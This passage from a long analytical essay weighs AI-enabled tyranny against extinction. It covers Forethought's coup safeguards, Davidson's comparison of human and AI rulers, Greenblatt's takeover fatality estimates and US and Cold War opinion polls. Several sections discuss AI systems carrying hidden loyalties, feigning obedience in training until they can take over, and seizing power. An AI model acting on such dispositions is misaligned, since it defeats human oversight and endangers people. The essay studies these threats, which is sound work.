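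The third danger is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and once AI speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead. Executives or officials might demand unmonitored access, citing security or productivity. They could then use the systems to hack the army's robots, design weapons in secret or find legal ways around a constitution.

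Each of these makes the others easier. Someone with exclusive access to the best research systems could plant loyalties that nobody else could detect. After a coup, the ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI, so strikes and desertions would achieve little. This would also remove the party sceptics whom Caplan thought dangerous to a regime. Foreign rivals might not survive either. Forethought thinks a coup in the country that leads in AI could enable its leaders to control the rest of the world. Whether that is plausible depends on how long the leading country keeps its advantage, which is also where Caplan and Bostrom differed.

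Plotters might succeed in a coup with AI systems that were only pretending to be obedient, and then lose power to those systems.

### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought recommends that AI systems obey the law and refuse to help anyone build hidden loyalties into AI. It also recommends that government AI not serve a political party, that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup.

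Technical measures would enforce the rules. Auditors would look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that produced it. Companies would divide the work of training between separate teams and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that they could detect later tampering. Security would have to withstand a company's own senior executives, who may be the most likely culprits.

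Forethought also wants more people to have information and access to AI capabilities, so that they can keep each other in check. How widely a company should share a capability depends on what the capability does. The public could have most strategic and planning abilities. Defenders of critical systems would get powerful hacking tools first, and several government bodies would oversee weapons research without making it widely available. Sharing dangerous abilities with everyone would help terrorists, but Forethought strongly opposes leaving those abilities with a single actor.

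A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that the leader can't change some of them, such as the terms of a supplier's contract, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. It adds that nobody yet knows who will be able to stage a coup, so even powerful people have a reason to support protections now. That reason weakens as it becomes clearer who will lead.

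### When survival could be worse than extinction

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) counts an unrecoverable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. Lasting tyranny could qualify, but only if it is bad enough. If a permanent ruler let most people live well, they would lose their freedom, but much else of value would survive.

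Let k be the value of the future under a tyrant, on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a good future is worth 1. In the earlier model, Lt/Lx is then 1 − k. Tyranny is as bad as extinction if k is 0, as in the worst form of Ord's dystopia, and worse if k is negative.

Some people argue that a future of mass suffering would have negative value, which would make it worse than no future at all. This argument depends on the assumptions that some lives are so miserable that it would be better if nobody lived them, and that a future could contain enough such lives to outweigh everything good in it. Extinction would at least prevent that suffering. A ruler might cause it out of cruelty or revenge, or let it happen out of indifference.

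Even a small chance of such a future can change which choice is better. Suppose every lasting tyranny would keep half the value of a good future. Tyranny is then half as bad as extinction, which is below the starting case's threshold of 0.6, so central control is the better choice. If one tyranny in ten would instead produce a future with a value of −3, the average value falls from 0.5 to 0.15. Tyranny is then 0.85 times as bad as extinction, and central control becomes the worse choice.

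The argument's weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate how negative the value of a lasting tyranny would be. Most people who have lived under terrible governments wanted to go on living, which suggests that life under tyranny is usually worth living. But many of them could hope that the regime would end or that their children would escape it, and a lasting tyranny would take away that hope.

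### Unchecked power under a kind ruler

A tyranny could also be comfortable. Caplan mentions Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the government needs little violence because people want to do what it asks. Someone who judges a tyranny only by the suffering it causes would find little wrong with that world.

The republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party) offers a different way to judge tyranny. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defined freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never use it. In the standard example, a slave has a kind master who may never give a harsh order, but the slave still lives by the master's permission and has good reason to flatter him and avoid displeasing him. On this view, the subjects of a benevolent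 AI-backed dictator are unfree from the first day. Forethought similarly calls an AI-enabled coup "wholly illegitimate", regardless of what the new rulers might do afterwards.

Critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere. If a ruler would almost certainly never interfere, they say, people have lost almost no freedom. This objection is weaker when a tyranny may last for centuries. Nobody can be sure that a ruler will stay kind for so long, or that a successor will be kind at all, and people would have no remedy if they were wrong.

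The argument from domination gives a reason to treat even a gentle tyranny as a serious loss, but it does not show that tyranny is as bad as extinction. Extinction leaves nobody to dominate, so someone who cared only about minimising domination would have to welcome it, and hardly anybody does. The argument also bears on how to design central control, because in Pettit's sense a powerful agency doesn't dominate people if they can contest its decisions and dismiss its leaders. The objection is to power that nobody can check, which would include the power of a gentle but uncontrollable AI over the people it kept alive.

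### Would human rulers be worse than AI rulers?

Supporters of central control often fear an AI takeover most, so the relevant comparison may be between human and AI rulers. Tom Davidson of Forethought leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

Davidson first compares average values, and expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life often still does when nobody is watching. But developers try to reward AI for being honest, patient and kind, and they can monitor it far more closely than a society can monitor its members.

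But the rulers would be the people or AI systems that had seized power, not a random sample, and this selection could reverse the comparison. Suppose the values of both groups follow bell curves, with higher scores for better values. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows much about what they will want. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the human rulers average about −1.5 and the AI rulers about −2.8, so the AI rulers are worse even though AI systems have better values on average. These numbers are invented, but Davidson draws a graph of the same kind.

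Davidson doesn't think a simple cut-off is right. Whether an AI system seizes power depends mainly on whether it accepts human correction and respects laws and people's freedom. Training might fail to instil these traits and still give the system fairly good long-term aims. In people, he thinks, the willingness to take over the world goes with narcissism, ruthlessness and a lack of empathy, so human rulers could be much worse than average.

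He also thinks people are more likely than AI to harm others out of sadism or revenge. An AI with strange goals might waste the future, but it would have no reason to torment anyone for pleasure. An AI able to take over the world would also probably be too capable to blunder into a disastrous war or exchange of threats, although a human ruler who took advice from AI could avoid those mistakes too.

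Davidson has several doubts about his own case. Developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success, with much less training in kindness, and the resulting drives could lead to a future with little human value. Human rulers might also behave better once secure. People often do cruel things to gain or keep power, and a ruler with complete control and unlimited wealth would have less need to.

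Many readers who discussed Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong disagreed with Davidson. One objected that AI trained by trial and error often learns a goal its trainers never intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Another argued that kind behaviour in training proves little, because a capable AI with any goal would behave well until it had the chance to take over. On that view, the average values of AI could be far worse than Davidson supposes.

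Other commenters thought human rule would be easier to recover from. A human ruler can die or have a change of heart, and usually wants other people around, if only to be admired or feared. Davidson replied that a ruler would ask a superintelligent AI how to stay in power, and another commenter pointed out that the advice could include how to become immortal. Another objection was that few dictators care what happens in distant galaxies, which might leave much of the future outside their influence. Someone answered that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might claim those galaxies' resources too.

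Much of this disagreement depends on how hard alignment is. A dictator may be a worse ruler than an AI that takes over if training usually produces decent values, because the AI may still have some of them. But if training mostly teaches AI to look decent, we have little reason to expect an AI that takes over to be kind, and human rule is probably safer. Current models behave well in most conversations, but both sides expect that, so it can't settle the question.

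### AI takeover and extinction

AI rulers would not necessarily kill everyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of the people then alive, on average across the possible outcomes.

Greenblatt considers three ways an AI might cause people's deaths. It might kill them to win or keep power, destroy their environment by covering the Earth with industry, or actively want them dead. Most of his estimate of extinction risk comes from industrial expansion. Without some reason to spare people, an AI with total power would probably end up killing everyone as a side effect. But sparing them might delay its expansion by less than a month, and would probably use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so an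 AI that cared about people even slightly, or expected to trade with others who did, might keep them alive. He thinks there is around a 70% chance that such a small motive exists and is enough to save them.

He separately estimates the chance of extinction at about 15% from industrial expansion, 4% from a wish to kill people and 5% from the takeover itself. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. One reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much more likely. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects people to fight back, so he thinks a takeover would probably end in either relatively few deaths or extinction.

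An estimate of AI takeover therefore overstates extinction risk for anyone who shares Greenblatt's view. If takeover were the only way AI could cause extinction, a policy would have to prevent 24 percentage points of takeover risk to remove the six points of extinction risk in the starting case. How much the distinction matters depends on a person's values. Someone who thinks life under AI rule would be 0.9 times as bad as extinction, because people would lose nearly all of their long-term future, would rate takeover as a whole about 0.93 times as bad. Someone who mainly wants living people to survive might rate life under AI rule only 0.2 times as bad as extinction, and would then rate takeover as a whole 0.4 times as bad.

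### Whether a single project would be safer

People have to weigh tyranny against extinction only if central control makes extinction less likely. Forethought analyzed a merger of all Western AGI projects and doubts that it would significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover.

A merger could help by increasing the American lead over China. With all the West's computing power in one place, the project might advance faster at first and then have enough of a lead to pause when the systems became dangerous. But a single project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and it could provoke China to blockade Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to stop, however large their lead.

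The effect on security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to secure, and more money and government help to secure them. Thieves would find it harder to steal the model's weights, but they would have more reason to try, and to try earlier. Forethought, which admits that it lacks expertise in security, sees no obvious reason why the US government could not protect several companies instead.

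Supporters of a merger can reasonably reply that every additional project gives somebody another chance to build a misaligned system, or in Bostrom's terms, is another draw from the urn. One careful project might also develop AI much more slowly than several competing ones. This reply depends on the project being careful and on China not speeding up. Forethought acknowledges that its own conclusion could be wrong if China could not keep pace or if regulation failed to restrain competing companies.

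A single project would also make hidden loyalties harder to detect. Nobody outside it would understand its systems well enough to audit them, and the AI systems doing an internal audit might share the loyalty they were looking for. If there were several comparable projects, their systems could monitor each other. This difficulty in auditing a single project could also help an AI with goals of its own, so the concentration that makes a coup easier may make an AI takeover easier too.

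Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates and helps to explain its conclusion. Suppose the risk were 10%, all of it extinction, and a merger eliminated it but added ten percentage points of tyranny risk, as in the starting case. The merger would be the better choice only if tyranny were less bad than extinction. If it added the same tyranny risk without reducing extinction risk, it would be the worse choice for anyone who thinks tyranny is bad at all.

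How AI projects are designed could matter more than how many there are. A central project might only train the basic models and test them for safety, then share them with competing companies to adapt and sell. Or companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. Forethought argues elsewhere that because the first AGI project could become a world government, it is more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run that project under a temporary agreement.

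These doubts are about merging companies that would keep building more powerful AI. They apply less to an international halt like the one MIRI proposes, which would also bind China, so neither country would have a merged rival to race against.

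## Opinion polls on each danger taken separately

Pollsters have asked the public about extinction from AI much more often than about tyranny. Most of the polls are American, and several of the main ones come from September 2026, when warnings about AI were prominent in the news. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) mentions that a researcher had just quit the AI company Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for American companies to cooperate on slowing down. People may have been more worried that month than usual.

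### Concern about extinction

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The wording makes it easy to answer "concerned", since someone can be concerned about a potential threat while thinking that humanity will almost certainly survive it.

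The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the news site Politico on 13–15 September, asking how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought this "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore. These labels are vague too, since one person might call a 2% chance of extinction moderate and another a 30% chance.

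According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry is broader than a fear of extinction, because an AI system could harm many people without endangering the species.

YouGov has the longest series of results. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. By the end of 2024, the total had fallen to 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs, though it was 49% among people who thought they knew a great deal about AI. YouGov found that concern rose again after March 2025.

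YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned about this has risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Liberals may have come to think that extinction is more likely. They may also have come to dislike AI companies, or a president who favours rapid development, and so report more concern about everything to do with AI. These figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

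The Politico results show a smaller political gap. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to think destruction almost certain.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after a week of warnings about the technology, also found that concern had grown.

### Slowing, pausing and regulating AI

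*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The survey ran on 24–28 September and used a panel that NORC designed to represent the US population. Of the respondents, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said it was developing at about the right speed and 8% said too slowly. About three quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

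Other pollsters found similar majorities before September. In May, 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast.

It is harder to find out how many people want development to stop, because the answer depends on the alternatives that a pollster offers:

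- Politico offered a pause because AI was already "good enough", or continued development because of the benefits. The pause got 48% and continued development 31%.
- The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
- The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. It also found nearly three quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development.

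Many people probably want caution and will support a pause if it is the only cautious option offered, but prefer a slowdown when they can choose one. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute's two percentages add up to well over 100, so many of its respondents must have accepted both policies.

Seeing a risk of extinction from AI does not always lead people to support a pause. In the Politico results, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. Among Trump voters, the figure is at least 16%. Some of these respondents may doubt that a pause would work, or think that the benefits of AI are worth the risk.

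Regulation is more popular than a pause. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, while 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development and 9% opposed them. According to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), 81% in the same poll put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults by the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 76% favoured making companies prove that their systems are safe before release and 12% opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum think the government has done too little.

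These results don't show support for central control, because a government could apply independent standards to a dozen competing companies without merging them or limiting who may enter the market. The only downside mentioned in any of these questions is slower progress. Nobody told the respondents that a regulator might use its powers to favour allies or silence critics, and some of the 86% might have answered differently if they had thought about that.

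### Misuse, surveillance and damage to democracy

Quinnipiac University also asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater worry for 52% of respondents, and AI agents for 33%.

Harmful humans include terrorists, criminals and hostile foreign governments as well as would-be dictators, so the 52% are not all people who fear tyranny more than AI takeover. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to make a biological weapon would have given the same answer as someone who fears a president or a chief executive. The first person has a reason to want fewer people to have powerful AI, which favours central control, while the second has a reason to want the opposite.

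Since 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 52% worried more about people misusing AI than about what AI would do by itself, at least 25% must have been in both groups.

A few surveys deal more directly with government and democracy. In August 2025 YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens whether AI's effect on various parts of life had so far been positive or negative. For democracy in the United States, 41% saw a negative effect and 10% a positive one, while 26% saw no real effect and 23% didn't know. For the running of local and national government, 40% saw a negative effect and 13% a positive one. More people, 58%, saw a negative effect on job security.

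In another survey, about technology in general, YouGov found that 76% of Americans were concerned about its effect on government surveillance and 41% about the possibility that a technology would end the human race. Surveillance may worry more people partly because it already exists, whereas people can only guess whether a technology will cause extinction.

None of these polls includes a question about lasting tyranny comparable to YouGov's question about the end of the human race. A person can say that AI has damaged democracy because fake videos circulated before an election, or that they dislike surveillance because the police use facial recognition. Those answers don't show what that person thinks about a ruler whom nobody can ever remove.

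### Both dangers in one list

The website Clearer Thinking published a study that comes closer to a direct comparison. In October 2025 Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 possible concerns, one at a time and in random order. The scale ran from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation came first and scams second. Four of the other concerns bear on who or what will hold power:

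| Rank | Concern | What participants read, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Regimes or other powerful bodies use AI for mass surveillance, manipulation and suppression of freedom |
| 5 | Concentration of power | A few people, companies or governments monopolise advanced AI and gain disproportionate control over society |
| 7 | Ceding control to AI | AI takes over more and more decisions, and people have less say over the future |
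| 13 | Superintelligence | In a hypothetical scenario, AI far surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, perhaps harmfully |

Authoritarian control scored clearly higher than superintelligence. The rank of concentration of power is less certain, because many neighbouring items had scores too close to separate in a sample of this size. Participants were worried about superintelligence as well, since the only concern to average below 2 ("somewhat concerned") was that AI systems might themselves suffer.

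This is the best evidence here that Americans worry more about oppressive rulers using AI than about AI escaping control. But the two dangers weren't described in equivalent terms. Superintelligence was called "hypothetical", and its short definition didn't mention anyone dying. Authoritarian control included surveillance that some governments already practise, and its definition didn't imply that the regime would be permanent. The order might have been different if the list had included both "AI kills everyone" and "a dictator uses AI to rule the world for ever".

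About half the participants also read a longer description of each concern. The description of superintelligence warned that it could end all life on Earth, but also that one person might control the world through it, so anyone who rated it was rating both dangers at once. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average by only 0.14 points, which could easily have been chance. Travis M. suggests that people may already have had settled views or been too worried for more detail to add much.

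People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the rest. The average correlation between any two concerns was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. So people seem to differ more in how much AI worries them overall than in whether they fear extinction or tyranny.

Politics made little difference either. Conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination, but Travis M. found no notable link between conservatism and any of the other 14 concerns, including concentration of power and superintelligence. The study had 403 participants, recruited through an online platform, and could have missed modest political differences. Unlike the YouGov survey of late 2024, it found no relationship between how much people thought they knew about AI and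 how worried they were.

### Whom people trust to control AI

Central control requires somebody to be in charge, and Americans don't trust most of the people who might be. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and only 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes towards AI had become less favourable after improving for two years, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of how businesses use it.

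Trust in the government is not much higher. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has changed little since 2023. In the September survey that Ortutay and Sanders report, 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. About four in ten trusted neither party on the issue, nearly two in ten trusted both equally, and the rest were split. Only about half of Democrats and Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters in February and March also found distrust of both parties.

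Pollsters can easily miss distrust of the parties if they ask only which would do better. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters that question in April, and 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. Only 3% chose neither, compared with about 40% in the Associated Press survey. Many who named a party may have thought it merely the less bad of the two.

The options offered also affect the results when pollsters ask who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry was the most popular single answer, but 61% chose some part of government and disagreed about which. When the Future of Life Institute offered different options, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent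 scientific organisations.

That result is almost the only evidence here on international bodies, and it only weakly suggests support for something like MIRI's treaty. People might like the idea of "international scientific organisations", which sound like groups of disinterested experts, but reject a treaty that would initially put the United States and China in charge.

Wanting to slow AI down is also different from wanting the government to control it. In the Fox News poll, women and younger voters were more likely to favour a slower pace, but leaned towards letting the industry monitor its own products. Men and voters over 65 preferred oversight by Congress.

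About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is one of the most popular goals in any of these surveys, but it leaves open who would be in charge. A treaty, a competitive market with strict safety rules, and a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would all satisfy it.

### Why the same fear can look common or rare

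The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all respondents, did not list AI.

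The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI therefore varies enormously with the question:

| What people were responding to | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% | Politico, September 2026 |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters | The Argument, May–June 2026 |
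| AI is one of up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% | YouGov, August 2025 |
| AI is one of the two most important issues | 6% of voters | The Argument, May–June 2026 |

The surveys took place over more than a year, so changes in opinion explain some of the variation, but not the difference between 27% and 6%, because the same people gave both answers. Someone can believe that AI will probably destroy humanity and still vote based on the cost of living, perhaps because the danger seems remote or because no candidate seems able to do anything about it.

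AI also looks less important when polls list it alongside other possible causes of extinction. In the August 2025 survey, people could choose up to three likely causes, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid or meteor. AI came fifth with 16%. In 2023, YouGov also found that at least four other possible causes concerned more people than AI did. But these causes can overlap. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI system kills most people with biological weapons, and a respondent who feared that outcome could reasonably have chosen "a pandemic".

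More Republicans (18%) than Democrats (12%) chose AI from the list, although Democrats and liberals usually worry more about it in the 2026 polls. Given the sample size, the difference may be chance. It may also reflect the limit of three choices, since 56% of Democrats used one on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

Economic worries also compete with worries about extinction. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control, they leaned towards the economy. In the Associated Press survey, where people could call several goals important, about as many wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

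Jain thinks the danger will stay theoretical for most people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. One piece of evidence is that voters surveyed by The Argument opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI is already most common. If Jain is right, the low priority people give the danger now is a poor guide to how they would react after a serious accident. There is also no particular reason to expect them to react by supporting central control, since an accident at a government project would suggest very different remedies from an accident with a model that anyone could download.

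### Why worry is not an exchange rate

A question about concern combines how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, which the earlier model kept separate. Some people who say they are very concerned about extinction think it is likely, while others think it is unlikely but so terrible that even a small chance is alarming.

For this reason, someone can worry more about tyranny and still be willing to risk it to prevent extinction. Suppose a respondent puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of lasting tyranny at 40%, and rates the badness of extinction at 100 and of tyranny at 30. If her worry follows expected loss, it comes to 10 for extinction and 12 for tyranny, so she would truthfully tell a pollster that tyranny worries her more. But because she thinks extinction is more than three times as bad, she would accept up to 3.3 percentage points of added tyranny risk to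 remove one point of extinction risk. Central control in the starting case adds only about 1.7 points of tyranny risk for each point of extinction risk it removes, so she should support it if she expects it to have those effects.

How worried a person is also doesn't show which policy they want, because that depends partly on what they expect each policy to do. Someone who worries about extinction, distrusts company leaders or supports safety standards could want one tightly guarded project, many regulated companies or no superintelligence at all.

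To measure how much of one risk people would accept to reduce the other, a pollster would have to describe a choice in which reducing one danger makes the other more likely, and state how much each risk changes. Without those numbers, respondents assume their own, and two people who choose the same answer may be accepting very different risks.

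## Polls that ask people to choose between catastrophe and domination

During the Cold War, pollsters asked people to choose between nuclear war and Communist rule, though they gave no probabilities. In 1961, when the Soviet Union was trying to push Western troops out of Berlin, Americans overwhelmingly chose war, while Britons either leaned towards Communist rule or refused to answer.

### Britain and the United States in 1961

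Britain's Gallup poll used the slogan itself: "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time magazine, which called the question "loaded", reported that 31% chose to be Red, 21% preferred nuclear war to Communist subjugation, and 48% refused to answer.

About 60% of those who answered chose Communist rule over war. But nearly as many people refused to answer as answered, so the share of everyone polled who preferred Communist rule could be anywhere from 31% to 79%. If just over 60% of those who refused preferred war, a majority of everyone polled did too.

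Some of the people who refused to choose were probably undecided, but others may have rejected the choice itself. In the same poll, 81% had faith in a summit meeting, and someone who expects talks to succeed has little reason to choose between surrender and death. Hook had made this objection to Russell, and it also appears in *Civil Defense*, an article responding to the American diplomat George Kennan's endorsement of "better Red than dead". According to the article, the United States had so far both stayed free and avoided nuclear war, and its task was to keep doing so.

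The American result comes from *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibit about civil defence, which reports that 82% of Americans in a poll during the Berlin crisis preferred a nuclear war to communism. The exhibit doesn't identify the pollster or quote the question. The wording could matter a lot, because people who would say they were willing to fight a nuclear war might hesitate to say they would rather be dead than live under communism.

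Whatever the wording, far more Americans than Britons gave an answer. Even if nobody in the American poll chose communism, at most 18% refused to answer or had no opinion, compared with 48% in Britain.

### Why the two countries may have differed

One possible reason is that more Americans expected to live through a war. Suppose that a free life is worth 1 to someone, death is worth 0 and life under Communist rule is worth k. If the survivors of a war would be free, war is the better choice for that person when the chance of surviving it is greater than k. Someone who sets k at 0.3 should choose war with an even chance of survival, but Communist rule with a 5% chance. Two people who dislike communism equally can therefore give opposite answers. (The calculation flatters war, since life afterwards would be grim, and it ignores everyone else's deaths.)

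Only 3% of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, according to Time. When Gallup asked Americans about their own chances several months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, 5% called them "very good", 37% "just 50-50" and 52% "poor". So 42% gave themselves at least an even chance. The British figure would not include people who thought their chances were even, so the gap between the countries may be smaller than it looks. But Britons had good reason to be gloomier, because Britain was smaller, more crowded and much closer to Soviet bases.

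Hopes of survival cannot explain the whole American result. Even if everyone in the 42% would have chosen war, the other 40 percentage points needed to reach 82% must have come from the 58% who rated their chances as poor or gave no opinion. At least two thirds of that group would therefore have chosen war too. This is only a rough check, because the two polls were more than a year apart and the missile crisis came between them.

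Answers may also have depended on what people thought the war would be about. Only one Englishman in eight thought Berlin was worth a nuclear war, and Time described a common view in pubs that Britain had no reason to fight for the Germans. Some Britons may have had Berlin in mind when they answered, and some Americans may have had in mind an invasion of the United States.

Americans also saw communism as a danger at home. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports a survey of 1,482 adults in January 1963, three months after the missile crisis. Asked to pick the country's most important problem from a list of eight, 31% chose communism in the United States and 24% chose the danger of a world war.

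That hostility would have made it awkward to tell an interviewer "I would rather live under communism." From 1949 the state of Georgia required all its employees, including teachers, to sign a loyalty oath, as the *Better Dead Than Red* exhibit documents. In 1954, 94% of Americans thought a college should fire a teacher who admitted to being a Communist, according to Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism*. Some of the 82% may have given the respectable answer rather than their own. Britons who felt a similar pressure may have refused to answer instead.

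### What Americans wanted their government to do

People who chose war over communism in a poll did not necessarily support risking war whenever communism was at stake. In September 1962 Gallup asked 1,701 Americans whether the United States should invade Cuba, a Communist country 90 miles from Florida. Smith's 2003 article breaks down the answers by whether people thought an invasion was likely to cause an all-out war with the Soviet Union. Of those who thought such a war likely, 19% favoured an invasion and 69% opposed it. Of those who thought it unlikely, 36% favoured an invasion.

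This does not contradict the 82%, because accepting a Communist Cuba is different from accepting a Communist America. It does show that people's support for a policy depended heavily on what they thought it would lead to. They were also willing to accept some danger. A month later, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade to force Soviet missiles out of Cuba and warned that nuclear war was possible. Gallup reached 553 listeners within hours, and 84% approved.

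Many Americans, like many Britons, also thought that both war and communism could be avoided. In January 1962, 53% believed a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible, and 35% believed it was impossible. People in the 53% who preferred war to communism were ranking two outcomes they may have expected to avoid.

### Later polls, with war left out or other options put in

The Christian Science Monitor's *When Americans would send in the troops* (1982) describes a Gallup International poll for the French magazine *Le Point*, which found that 83% of 2,748 Americans would rather fight than submit to Soviet domination, almost the same as the 82% in 1961. But the newspaper's account of the question doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Someone who answered "fight" may have been imagining a war that the United States could win with tanks and aircraft, so the similarity is weak evidence that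 Americans' willingness to accept a nuclear war had stayed the same.

Other surveys suggest that both nuclear war and communism had come to look worse to Americans. In Smith's compilation of polls, the share who called communism the worst kind of government rose from 44% in 1973 to 61% in 1982. By 1984, according to the *Foreign Affairs* article *Public mood*, Americans thought that their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear exchange. A person with both beliefs has a strong reason to look for another option. When NBC News and the Associated Press asked about nuclear disarmament in May 1982, 50% wanted the United States to disarm if the Soviet Union did too, 14% wanted it to disarm on its own, and 28% did not want it to disarm at all.

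In Western Europe, too, few people chose to give way when they could pick something less drastic. Voorhoeve, in *Pacifist-Neutralism in Western Europe*, reports a survey from March 1981 that asked people in five countries how their country could best provide for its security:

| Option | UK | France | West Germany | Netherlands | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO as it now operates | 35% | 10% | 57% | 31% | 57% |
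| NATO, with Europe paying more and having more say | 16% | 11% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Withdraw forces from NATO but stay in it for other purposes* | 9% | 28% | 8% | 11% | 6% |
| A West European force not allied to the United States | 15% | 13% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Greater accommodation to Soviet interests | 3% | 7% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Don't know | 24% | 33% | 5% | 27% | 18% |

*In France this option was to rely mainly on the country's own forces and remain in the alliance.

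Only 3% of Britons chose greater accommodation to Soviet interests, although it is much milder than Communist rule, which 31% had chosen over being dead in 1961. A change of opinion over 20 years may explain part of the difference, but the later question also offered four other options, none of which involved being dead. When the choice was only between NATO and neutrality, 20% of Britons picked neutrality.

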